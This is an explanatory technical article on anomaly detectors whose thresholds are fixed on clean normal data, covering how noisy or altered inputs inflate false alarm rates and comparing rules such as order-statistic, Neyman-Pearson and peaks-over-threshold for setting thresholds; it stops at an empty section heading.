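# Fixed anomaly-detection thresholds and inputs altered at test time

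## Anomaly scores, thresholds and altered inputs

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from an expected pattern, such as a failing machine among healthy ones or an intrusion in ordinary network traffic. Anomalies are rare, and many take forms that nobody has recorded before, so a common approach is to train a detector on normal examples alone. The detector then gives every new input a number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit, the threshold. A higher score means a more unusual input. (Some methods run the scale the other way; a change of sign converts them.)

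Engineers usually set the threshold once, from the scores of clean normal data, before the detector goes into service. Later inputs can be messier, as when a loose cable or a worn sensor changes the readings from a healthy machine. The scores then rise while the model and the threshold stay the same, so normal inputs begin to set off alarms. Because normal inputs vastly outnumber anomalies, even a modest rise in their scores can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

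### From a reading to an alarm

A server, for example, reports its processor load, temperatures, fan speeds and power draw every few minutes, and an autoencoder can turn each set of readings into a single score. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input under a restriction that stops it from simply copying.

Borghesi, Lombardi and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection using Autoencoders in High Performance Computing Systems*, trained a separate autoencoder for each node (each individual computer) that they studied in D.A.V.I.D.E., an Italian supercomputer with 45 nodes. Every input held 166 measurements, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and aggregated over five minutes. In healthy operation these measurements move together: a heavier load draws more power and heats the processor. Training on healthy periods adjusts the network until it reproduces such combinations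 closely. A combination that breaks the pattern comes out wrong, and the size of the mistake, the reconstruction error, serves as the anomaly score. For $d$ measurements $x_i$ with reconstructions $\hat{x}_i$,

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i-\hat{x}_i|.$$

Some detectors square the differences instead, as *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) does for engine sensors. Squaring gives one large error more weight than several small ones with the same total.

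To test the score, the D.A.V.I.D.E. team fixed the processors of some nodes at their lowest or highest speed. The average error was then 14.54 times the error on the training data, compared with 1.08 times for healthy readings left out of training. The second figure is probably too optimistic, because the team split the healthy readings at random and so training and test readings often came from the same hours. It gives little idea of how well the network would reproduce readings from a later month.

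The remaining step is to set the threshold. For one node, 95% of the healthy scores were below 0.082, so a threshold at that value flags the other 5%. This intended share is the nominal false positive rate. A node that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so it would raise about 14 false alarms a day even if every sensor worked perfectly, and 45 such nodes would raise about 650.

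The calibration set is the set of normal examples whose scores engineers use to set the threshold. They can set it at a percentile of those scores or at a number of standard deviations above the mean. A clean-fixed threshold is one that engineers set this way and never change in use. By contrast, *Merlion* (Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source library whose evaluation routine imitates live use by retraining the whole model at a regular interval, such as once a day.

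### Why rare anomalies make precision fragile

An alarm on a normal input is a false positive, and an alarm on a real anomaly is a true positive. The realised false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm in use. It matches the nominal rate only while normal inputs keep scoring as the calibration set did. The true positive rate is the share of real anomalies that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies.

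Precision depends on how common anomalies are. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are anomalous, the true positive rate is $t$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A data centre with about 3,500 servers, each read every five minutes, produces 1,000,000 inputs a day. If 1,000 of these are anomalous and the detector catches 90% of them, it raises 900 true alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, the 999,000 normal inputs produce 9,990 false alarms, and precision is about 8%. If noise in the readings raises the false positive rate to 35% while the detector still catches 900 anomalies, false alarms rise to 349,650 and only about one alarm in 390 is real.

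| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Analyst hours a day spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% | 83 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% | 833 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.8% | 4,163 |
| 35% | 349,650 | 0.26% | 29,138 |

The last column assumes that an analyst checks 12 alerts an hour, a rate that Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, takes from earlier work. At 1%, the false alarms alone would occupy 104 people working eight-hour shifts, rising to more than 3,600 people at 35%. A false-positive flood is a rise in false alarms so large that nobody can check them any longer.

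People easily take a 1% false positive rate to mean that 99% of alarms will be right. This is the base-rate fallacy, which the security researcher Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 2000. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Erbacher found papers that use "false alarm rate" for false positives divided by normal inputs, others that divide by all alarms, and some that count missed attacks. The detector in the second row of the table has a false alarm rate of 1% by the first definition and 92% by the second.

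Test data can also hide the problem. In SMD, a public dataset of server measurements, 4.16% of the test time steps are anomalous, according to *AdaTrendLike* (2026). A detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 80% there, ten times its precision in the data centre above. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision is misleading when the test data contain too many of the rare events. It recommends discussing false positives in relation to the number of normal inputs, so that readers can judge the workload.

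A detector with a very low false positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (Dhyani and Mukherjea, 2026) compared six models on records from IBM's cloud. The paper's improved autoencoder had the fewest false positives. It wrongly flagged 66 normal cases and correctly passed 25,548, a false positive rate of about 0.26%. It caught 5 of 18 anomaly windows, so its precision was 7%. Missed anomalies partly explain that figure, but even if the model had caught all 18 with the same 66 false alarms, its precision would have been only 21%.

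Researchers often report a different measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal input, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. It does not depend on a threshold, which is why *RUAD* (2022), a later study of anomaly detection in supercomputers, uses the curve instead of choosing one. For the same reason, the AUROC can completely fail to reflect a surge in false alarms. If a fault added the same amount to every score, the AUROC would not change, even as many normal inputs rose above a fixed threshold.

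### What can alter the inputs

A test-time perturbation is a change to the inputs that a detector meets in use, with the training data, the model and the calibration set left untouched. The main kinds are these:

- Random noise adds an error to each reading. *SynTSBench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, uses several forms of it, including heavy-tailed noise, in which most errors are small and a few are enormous. Its harshest setting gives the noise ten times the power of the signal.
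- Spikes are isolated wild values, such as a single temperature reading of 900 degrees.
- Missing blocks appear when a network or a collecting program fails. Software often fills the gap with zeros or with the last known value, and the detector then scores the filler.
- Frozen sensors repeat one value. The value may be quite ordinary, and the error appears only because the other measurements move on without it.
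- Scaling drift multiplies readings by a factor that slowly moves away from 1, as an ageing power meter might.
- Blur and compression remove fine detail from images and recordings. They can lower a reconstruction error as well as raise it, since a smooth picture is easier to reproduce.
- Deliberate changes come from someone who chooses the alteration with the detector in mind, to hide an attack or to provoke false alarms.

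*Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats missing values and uneven sampling as conditions that detectors must handle in practice.

The harm a fault does depends on how many measurements it affects. Suppose a sensor on the supercomputer node should read 0.6 but returns 0, and the autoencoder still reconstructs about 0.6. Averaged over 166 measurements, the error adds less than 0.004 to the score, which is small compared with a threshold of 0.082. If a data-collection program fails and zeroes 25 such sensors at once, the errors add 0.09, enough to trigger an alarm on a healthy node. The true effect may well be larger, because false inputs also disturb the reconstruction of the measurements around them.

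The anomaly score does not indicate the cause of an anomaly. *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) includes unexpected spikes and missing values among the anomalies that an autoencoder should catch. *Detecting the Unexpected* (2026), on bridge monitoring, likewise lists sensor malfunctions, structural damage and vehicle accidents as events that raise the reconstruction error. Whether an alarm on a corrupted reading is false therefore depends on the detector's purpose. The alarm is useful to a technician who maintains the sensors, but it is a false alarm for an engineer looking for cracks.

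Contaminated training data are a separate problem from altered test inputs, although papers often discuss both under "robustness". A model trained on anomalies may learn to reproduce them well, so that later anomalies of the same kind score low. The usual danger is therefore a missed anomaly rather than a false alarm. *COMET* (2026) injected anomalies into 5%, 10% and 25% of the training time steps, retrained the models and left the test sets unchanged. Its detector held up on four of five datasets, but the experiment cannot show how noisy test inputs would affect it. *AdaTrendLike* tests the two problems separately. One experiment puts abnormal samples into the training data, and another adds level shifts and slope changes to the test set, across 10% to 50% of the time steps and features.

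A lasting change in what is normal is harder to distinguish from a perturbation. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) gives the example of customers whose power consumption changes after they restructure their internal network. The meters are still accurate, but the model is out of date. Similarly, a new application in a data centre might make every server run hotter permanently. The remedy is to retrain the model, or at least to recalibrate by setting a new threshold from fresh normal data without changing the model. A perturbation instead requires repairing the sensor, after which the old threshold fits again.

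A measurement fault that nobody repairs is hard to distinguish from a real change in what is normal. If a power meter reads 8% high for two years, its anomaly scores can look the same as they would if normal power use had risen. To tell which has happened, someone has to compare the meter with another instrument.

### What false alarms cost the people who check them

Security teams report the burden of alerts most often. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they spend most of their time sorting alerts and gathering data by hand, which leaves little time to seek out threats. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) describes similar complaints of false positives and alert fatigue in a survey by Filigran, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the results. Zohrevand and Glässer note that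 administrators who face too many alarms become more likely to ignore the next one. Dhyani and Mukherjea point out that when software acts on alarms automatically, spurious alerts can make a cloud service add computing capacity it does not need.

Some practitioners accept many false positives. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which concerns attackers who misuse a computer's own built-in tools, reports far more false positives than expected, but still recommends having analysts sift through them rather than risk missing an attack. This is sensible as long as the analysts can keep up. With 349,650 false alarms a day, most of the 900 real alarms would go unread.

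In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025), Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice describe how the company manages thousands of alerts that predict failures in aircraft parts. They warn that alerts that are never retired lead to fatigue among operators and distrust of alerts in general. In one case, the supplier of a cooling-air valve on the 737 MAX redesigned it to stop a seal from tearing, which made the alerts for that fault obsolete on every modified aircraft. Boeing has been switching those alerts off airline by airline as each reports the change, a process that has taken years and is not finished.

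The engineers give no figure for the hours or money lost. They propose to identify weak alerts by how often operators reject them or let them expire, allowing for gaps in the data and shortages of spare parts. This takes little work because no one has to investigate each alert. But after many false alarms, a worn-down operator may also reject good alerts, which would then be counted as bad.

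## Setting a threshold on clean data

To set a threshold on clean data, engineers keep some normal data out of training and score it with the finished model. They then decide what share of normal inputs they will accept flagging and calculate the score that only this share should exceed. A mistake in any of these steps can make the threshold too low before any inputs are altered, and engineers may later mistake the extra false alarms for an effect of noise.

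### Keeping calibration data out of training

*Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* (Keevers, 2020) divides the normal data into three parts. A training set is used to fit the model, a validation set (the calibration set) to set the threshold, and a test set to confirm the false positive rate. Keevers expects the validation and test sets to give similar false positive rates, because the threshold is a single number and fitting it carries little risk of overfitting.

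The model itself can overfit much more. Training adjusts its many weights to particular examples, so it often reproduces those examples better than new ones and gives them lower scores. A network that had memorised its training set would give every training example a score of zero. A threshold based on those scores would also be zero, and almost every new input would set off an alarm. Milder overfitting also causes extra false alarms. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution and new normal inputs score twice as high on average as training examples. A threshold that flags 1% of the training examples then flags 10% of the new normal inputs.

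In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026) found this bias in PatchCore, which detects defects in photographs of manufactured goods. PatchCore stores small patches of its normal training images and scores a new image by how far its patches are from the nearest stored ones. Because the stored patches come from the training images, those images score lower than normal images not used in training. With a threshold based on the training images, PatchCore flagged many normal test images as defective.

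Thresholds based on training scores are nevertheless common. *$K^4$* (2025), a paper on anomalies in computer logs, describes a fixed percentile of the training scores, such as the 95th, as the straightforward solution for unlabelled data. Such a threshold is safe only if new normal data score about the same as the training data, and checking this requires held-out data anyway.

The held-out data should also differ from the training data in the ways that future data will. A random split, like that of the D.A.V.I.D.E. readings, does not achieve this. Dietz, Klede and colleagues (2026), in *ContraLog*, split computer logs in time order, with the oldest 60% for training. Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions*, wanted a detector that would work on a new household's solar heating from the first day, so they put each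 installation in only one set, with 30 for training, 9 for validation and 44 for testing.

Unnoticed anomalies in the calibration set cause the opposite error, a threshold that is too high. *DQS* (2025) used the highest validation score as its threshold. Larger validation sets contained more anomalies, so a very high score became more likely and the threshold rose above its best value. A percentile is less sensitive to anomalies, since one among 1,000 scores moves it by about one rank.

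### Choosing the nominal false positive rate

The nominal rate should depend on how many alarms people can check. In the data centre with 999,000 normal inputs a day, five analysts who each check 12 alerts an hour for eight hours can handle 480 alerts a day. Even if they did nothing else, the nominal rate could be at most 480/999,000, or about 0.05%.

The best threshold also depends on how rare anomalies are. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector for images that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier, so the altered images are the anomalies. They calculated a lower bound on the share of images that the classifier and detector together would handle correctly. Without assuming how common attacks were, they found that the bound was highest at a false positive rate of 10%. When they assumed that at most 1% of images were attacks, it was highest at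 a false positive rate of 1%. The calculation requires sample attacks, which many users of anomaly detectors lack.

### Standard deviations and percentiles

Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be the calibration scores, $\alpha$ the nominal false positive rate and $\tau$ the threshold. A common rule takes the mean score $\bar S$ and adds $k$ standard deviations $\hat\sigma$:

$$\tau=\bar S+k\hat\sigma .$$

Setting the threshold $k$ standard deviations above the mean requires only two estimates, so it works with few examples, but the false positive rate depends on the shape of the score distribution. If the scores are Gaussian, 0.135% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean $\theta$, so the same threshold is $4\theta$, and $e^{-4}$ or 1.8% of scores exceed it. In the data centre, these rates would produce about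 1,350 and 18,300 false alarms a day. Without an assumption about the shape, theory guarantees only that the rate is at most $1/(1+k^2)$, or 10% for three standard deviations.

Anomaly scores are often far from Gaussian. *$K^4$* notes that detectors based on density estimates tend to produce exponential or gamma-like scores. A measurement by Yun and colleagues also suggests a departure from Gaussian values. They set the normal limit at the mean plus three standard deviations for each of seven or eight steps through a neural network. If the values had been Gaussian, at most 1.1% of harmlessly altered images (eight times 0.135%) should have exceeded at least one limit, but an average of 3.57% did.

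The empirical percentile avoids the question of shape. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, estimate the false positive rate at each possible threshold from normal data outside the training set. Engineers then choose the lowest threshold at which the estimate stays within $\alpha$:

$$\tau=\inf\Big\{t:\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[S_i>t]\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

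(The paper prints the supremum, which would always be infinite; the infimum gives the intended threshold.) With the scores sorted as $S_{(1)}\le\dots\le S_{(n)}$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil n(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The rule assumes that the sample is large enough to represent the upper tail. Cools and colleagues first smooth the sample with kernel density estimation, which replaces each score with a small bump and adds the bumps together. They then take the 97.5th percentile of the smooth curve. Smoothing makes the threshold depend less on any single score, but it adds an assumption about the width of the bumps.

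### The order-statistic rule and its proof

The empirical percentile is slightly too low on average. With 100 scores and a nominal rate of 1%, it is the 99th score in order, and a new normal input has a 2/101 chance of exceeding that, almost twice the nominal rate. The order-statistic rule corrects this by counting the future input as one more member of the sample:

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad \tau=S_{(k)}.$$

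For 100 scores and a 1% rate, $k$ is 100, so the threshold is the highest score. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. A finite threshold therefore requires at least $1/\alpha-1$ examples, which is 19 for a 5% rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

Yun and colleagues prove that a future normal input raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. The proof assumes that nobody used the calibration set to fit the model or any other part of the scoring. It also assumes exchangeability, which means that one could swap the calibration scores and the future score $S_{n+1}$ without changing their joint distribution. The future score is then equally likely to be the lowest, the highest or anything in between. If there are no ties, its rank $R$ among all $n+1$ scores takes each value from 1 to $n+1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$. An alarm occurs only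 when the future score exceeds the $k$-th lowest calibration score, which means that $R$ is greater than $k$. There are $n+1-k$ such ranks, so

$$P(S_{n+1}>\tau)=\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}\le\alpha ,$$

where the inequality holds because $k\ge(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. Ties can only lower the probability, since an alarm requires a strictly higher score.

The proof does not require a good model or any particular distribution, but it does require every rank to be equally likely for the future score. A test-time perturbation breaks this condition because the calibration scores come from clean inputs and the future score from an altered one, so swapping them would change the joint distribution. The remaining steps still hold because they only count ranks. If noise raises the scores, the future score tends to land among the highest ranks. In the worst case, a perturbation raises every normal input's score above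 all the calibration scores, and the false positive rate is 100% however many calibration examples there are. In a test by Yun and colleagues, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate flagged 35% of normal images after they added Gaussian noise.

Exchangeability can also fail when every reading is accurate. Keevers gives the example of normal data from two groups, one with 97% of the inputs and the other with 3%. A detector that flags unusual values at an overall rate of 5% may flag nearly all of the smaller group and only about 2% of the larger one. If the smaller group later grew to 30% of the inputs, the overall rate would rise to about 31%, although each group would look the same as before. Idle and busy servers could form two such groups.

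Keevers's remedy is to train a detector for each group, give each its own threshold at a false positive rate of $\alpha$, and raise an alarm only when all the detectors flag an input. The overall false positive rate then stays within $\alpha$ for any mixture of the groups, provided that each detector's rate on its own group is at most $\alpha$. This method misses more anomalies, because an anomaly that resembles any one of the groups raises no alarm.

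### Guarantees for a single calibration set

The order-statistic guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets. Engineers draw only one, and its threshold has a fixed false positive rate that may be above or below $\alpha$. Yun and colleagues measured this variation by drawing 100 calibration sets of each size and testing every threshold on the same 5,000 normal images. At a nominal 5%, sets of 100 gave an average rate of 5.25%, but one in twenty gave more than 8.3%. With sets of 1,000, one in twenty gave more than 6.2%. The standard deviation of the rate fell from 2.00 percentage points for sets of 100 to 0.25 for sets of 2,500. The 0.25 is too low because the larger sets all came from the same 5,000 images and overlapped heavily. For independent sets of 2,500, the theoretical value is about 0.44.

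Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed how often a threshold set at the plain empirical percentile exceeds its target false positive rate. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 points divided about equally between two Gaussian classes, and set a threshold on each for a 5% false positive rate. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the estimated rate over five parts of the data, did no better. This is expected, because an estimate centred on the right value is too low about half the time.

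Their alternative, the Neyman-Pearson rule, limits the probability $\delta$ of drawing a calibration set whose threshold has a true rate above $\alpha$. Let $q$ be the score that exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of normal inputs exceed. A threshold at $S_{(k)}$ flags too many inputs only if it lies below $q$, which requires at least $k$ of the $n$ calibration scores to lie below $q$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$. If the scores are independent draws from the same distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability, the number below $q$ follows a binomial distribution. The rule therefore takes the lowest rank that keeps the binomial probability within $\delta$:

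$$k^*=\min\Big\{k:\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom nj(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{n-j}\le\delta\Big\},\qquad \tau=S_{(k^*)}.$$

This needs more data. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if even the highest calibration score cannot keep the risk within $\delta$, no lower score can. The highest score is too low with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, which leads to the minimum in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019):

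$$n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the required number of normal examples is 59 at a 5% rate, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%, or roughly $3/\alpha$. The five analysts in the data centre, with their limit of 0.05%, would need about 6,200 independent examples, compared with about 2,100 for the order-statistic rule.

The table gives the rank each rule selects and, in brackets, the resulting average false positive rate on clean data. The Neyman-Pearson column uses 95% confidence.

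| Nominal rate | Calibration scores | Empirical percentile | Order-statistic rule | Neyman-Pearson rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 95th (5.9%) | 96th (5.0%) | 99th (2.0%) |
| 5% | 1,000 | 950th (5.1%) | 951st (5.0%) | 962nd (3.9%) |
| 1% | 100 | 99th (2.0%) | 100th (1.0%) | impossible |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990th (1.1%) | 991st (1.0%) | 996th (0.5%) |

The higher threshold also misses more anomalies, though the difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. An engineer who sets one threshold for years of use has good reason to accept the extra misses. A company that calibrates thousands of similar machines separately may care more about the average false-alarm rate, since high rates on some machines are largely offset by low rates on others.

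*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) applies the Neyman-Pearson rule to a detector of altered images, using 50,000 normal images for calibration. The detector raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 other normal images and caught 99.97% of successful attacks. The strongest competing method raised 89 false alarms and caught 95.56%. The rule alone doesn't explain these results, because a second classifier had to confirm every alarm. That classifier can only remove alarms, so the rule's guarantee on false alarms still holds for the combined detector.

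Independence is the harder condition to meet with machine data. A server's temperature barely changes in five minutes, so 1,000 consecutive readings may contain no more information than a few dozen independent ones. The binomial calculation and the minimum of 59 or 299 examples both assume independence. The Neyman-Pearson rule is no more robust to perturbation than the order-statistic rule. Noise changes the distribution of future scores, so the 95% confidence applies only to clean inputs.

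### Very low false positive rates

Sometimes the target is so low that the calibration set contains no score high enough. With 10,000 scores and a target of one false alarm per 100,000 normal inputs, the order-statistic rule gives an infinite threshold. The peaks-over-threshold method, from extreme value theory, extrapolates instead. Engineers choose a high starting level $u$, such as the 98th percentile of the calibration scores, and look only at how far the scores above it exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution when $u$ is high enough:

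$$P(S-u>y\mid S>u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\beta$ describes the typical size of the excesses, and the shape $\xi$ describes how slowly the tail dies away. A value of zero gives an exponential tail, a positive value a heavier one and a negative value a tail with an upper limit. If $N_u$ of the $n$ scores exceed $u$, solving for the level that a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs should exceed gives

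$$\tau=u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\Big(\frac{\alpha n}{N_u}\Big)^{-\xi}-1\right],$$

or $\tau=u-\beta\ln(\alpha n/N_u)$ when $\xi$ is zero.

The extrapolation is sensitive to $\xi$. In the example, 200 scores lie above the 98th percentile, which gives $\xi$ a standard error of about 0.07. If the fitted $\xi$ is zero, the threshold is $7.6\beta$ above $u$. Moving $\xi$ two standard errors either way while holding $\beta$ fixed puts the threshold anywhere from $4.7\beta$ to $13.6\beta$ above $u$. The method also assumes that the excesses are independent and that future scores have the same tail, which a noisy sensor can change completely. Streaming versions update the fit during operation.

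### Thresholds chosen with test labels

Many benchmark results come from thresholds that no engineer could have set in advance. The usual measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{true positive rate}}{\text{precision}+\text{true positive rate}}.$$

Researchers try every possible threshold on the labelled test data and report the highest F1. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the result as an upper limit on performance, reached with perfect threshold tuning. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) defends the practice as a standard protocol that compares the quality of models' anomaly scores without penalising a model for a poor threshold rule. The practice is reasonable for comparing models, but it does not show how they would perform in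 use.

Some studies go further and recommend the threshold that performed best. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), which studies a research reactor, tried thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the scores on normal data and adopted the one with the highest F1 on data that included known abnormal profiles.

Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 on altered test data hides the errors a fixed threshold would make when the alteration shifts the scores. Like the AUROC, the best F1 does not change when a fault adds the same amount to every test score, because the best threshold rises by that amount too. A benchmark that searches for a new threshold after adding noise therefore measures only whether the noise mixes up normal and anomalous scores.

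In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools and colleagues tested what happens when the labels run short. They used MVTec AD, a public set of photographs covering 15 kinds of objects and textures. In one experiment, they set the threshold with between 10% and 100% of the labelled defects, repeated this ten times at each level, and tested it on the full set. With 10% of the defects, the detector missed 30 of 92 damaged pieces of leather and 58 of 119 damaged screws. In another, they left out whole types of defect. Without two kinds of surface damage to tiles, the threshold missed 28 of 30 defects, although it had caught them all when both were included. (The paper describes the thresholds as maximising the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so the authors presumably mean a point on the underlying curve.)

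These experiments show that a few labelled anomalies are a poor basis for a threshold, but the resulting errors are missed defects rather than false alarms. The evidence on false alarms comes from a paper that proposes an extension of Dinomaly and compares the two detectors. Each detector had one threshold based on test labels and another at the 97.5th percentile of smoothed scores from normal training images.

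| Detector | Source of threshold | Accuracy | True positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | Labelled test images | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Dinomaly | Normal training images | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Authors' extension | Labelled test images | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Authors' extension | Normal training images | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

In the first row, Dinomaly's scores separate normal images from defective ones almost perfectly, which suggests that only the threshold was wrong. The paper instead attributes Dinomaly's fall to an inability to tell the two groups apart without test labels. Like PatchCore, Dinomaly gave lower scores to its training images than to new normal images. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it flagged roughly 70% of the normal test images, against a nominal 2.5%. The same arithmetic gives about 12% for the extension, which used a reserved quarter of the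 normal training images to set its threshold. These figures are rough because they rest on rounded averages and because some of the "normal" test images have visible defects, such as a cracked hazelnut. None of these images had been perturbed, so perturbation did not cause the excess.

### Percentile thresholds compared with hindsight

Other studies disagree about how much performance a detector loses when its threshold is set from normal data alone. *NV-Tesseract-AD* (2026) found a large loss. The best possible threshold gave an F1 of 0.244 and a tuned rule reached 0.218, but the default label-free rules fell much further below the best.

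Dietz and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of held-out normal scores for logs from three computer systems. The F1 scores were 83.1%, 96.9% and 97.4%, and the best thresholds in hindsight would have raised each by less than one percentage point. Their precision and true positive rates imply actual false positive rates of 4.9%, 5.6% and 5.2%, close to the nominal 5%. The threshold therefore worked as intended on clean data, even though the test logs were newer than the training logs.

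The small difference in F1 offers limited reassurance, because half of the test sequences were anomalous and false alarms have little effect on F1 when anomalies are that common. For the first system, the best threshold was at about the 97.9th percentile. Using it would have cut the nominal false positive rate from 5% to 2.1% but raised F1 by only 0.8 points. In the data centre, the same change would remove more than 28,000 false alarms a day.

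Ebmeier and colleagues tested thresholds at two percentiles on solar heating systems. They scored each day once and set the thresholds using data from installations that had run mostly without faults. About 17% of the test days were faulty. The table compares their neural network with three simpler or older methods, two of which use principal component analysis (PCA), a linear technique.

| Method | F1, best threshold in hindsight | F1, 95th percentile | F1, 99th percentile |
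|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' network | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| PCA, rescaled reconstruction error | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PCA, density | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Convolutional forecaster | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Every method comes within 0.04 of its best possible score at the better percentile, but which percentile is better depends on the method. An engineer without labelled faults would not know which to use. Ebmeier and colleagues treat the percentile as a setting to tune from operating experience, weighing missed faults against false alarms.

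They also calculated F1 separately for each installation and averaged the results, so that installations with long records would not dominate. For their network, a threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores gave an average F1 of 0.50, while one tuned on labelled faults from all the other test installations gave 0.46.

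## Calculating how a perturbation changes the false alarm rate

When the threshold is fixed on clean data, a perturbation can change the false positive rate only by moving the scores of normal inputs. An engineer who knows roughly how far these scores move can therefore calculate the new rate in advance, without any examples of anomalies.

### Shifted and widened scores

Suppose the scores of clean normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below $x$. A threshold with a nominal false positive rate of $\alpha$ lies $z$ standard deviations above the mean, where $z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. The value of $z$ is 2.33 for a nominal rate of 1% and 1.64 for 5%.

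Now suppose that a perturbation raises the mean score by $d$ clean standard deviations and multiplies the spread by $r$. The threshold then lies only $(z-d)\sigma$ above the new mean. If the scores are still Gaussian, dividing this distance by the new standard deviation, $r\sigma$, gives the realised false positive rate:

$$f=1-\Phi\left(\frac{z-d}{r}\right).$$

With an unchanged spread ($r=1$), a shift of one standard deviation raises a nominal 1% false alarm rate to 9.2%, and a shift of two raises it to 37%. A wider spread also causes false alarms without a shift in the mean (last column of the table), as when noise raises some scores and lowers others.

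| Nominal rate | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | No shift, spread × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 14% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 37% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 13% | 26% | 64% | 14% |
| 10% | 22% | 39% | 76% | 20% |

The same shift causes a larger relative rise in false alarms when the threshold is stricter. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies false alarms by about 18 at a nominal rate of 0.1%, by 9 at 1% and by 5 at 5%. A Gaussian tail falls proportionally faster further out, so a stricter threshold has more scores just below it for each one above. For a small shift, the rate grows by a factor of about $1+d\,\varphi(z)/\alpha$, where $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density, and $\varphi(z)/\alpha$ rises from 2.1 at a nominal 5% to 3.4 at 0.1%.

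A strict threshold still produces fewer false alarms in total than a loose one, but a team that planned its work around the nominal rate will fall behind at a smaller shift. The five analysts in the data centre could handle a nominal rate of 0.05%, or about 500 false alarms a day. A shift of one standard deviation raises the rate to 1.1%, or about 11,000 a day.

These figures assume that the scores have a Gaussian tail. If the scores are exponential instead, adding one standard deviation to them multiplies the false positive rate by $e$, about 2.7, at any nominal rate below 37%. Doubling exponential scores, as in the earlier example of overfitting, turns a nominal rate of $\alpha$ into $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so 5% becomes 22% and 0.1% becomes 3.2%.

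Engineers can estimate $d$ and $r$ by altering some held-out normal inputs and scoring them again. With 100 inputs and a spread close to the original, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.1, which places a true rate of 9.2% between roughly 6% and 13%. If the altered scores are clearly not Gaussian, counting how many exceed the threshold is safer.

### Weak noise across many measurements

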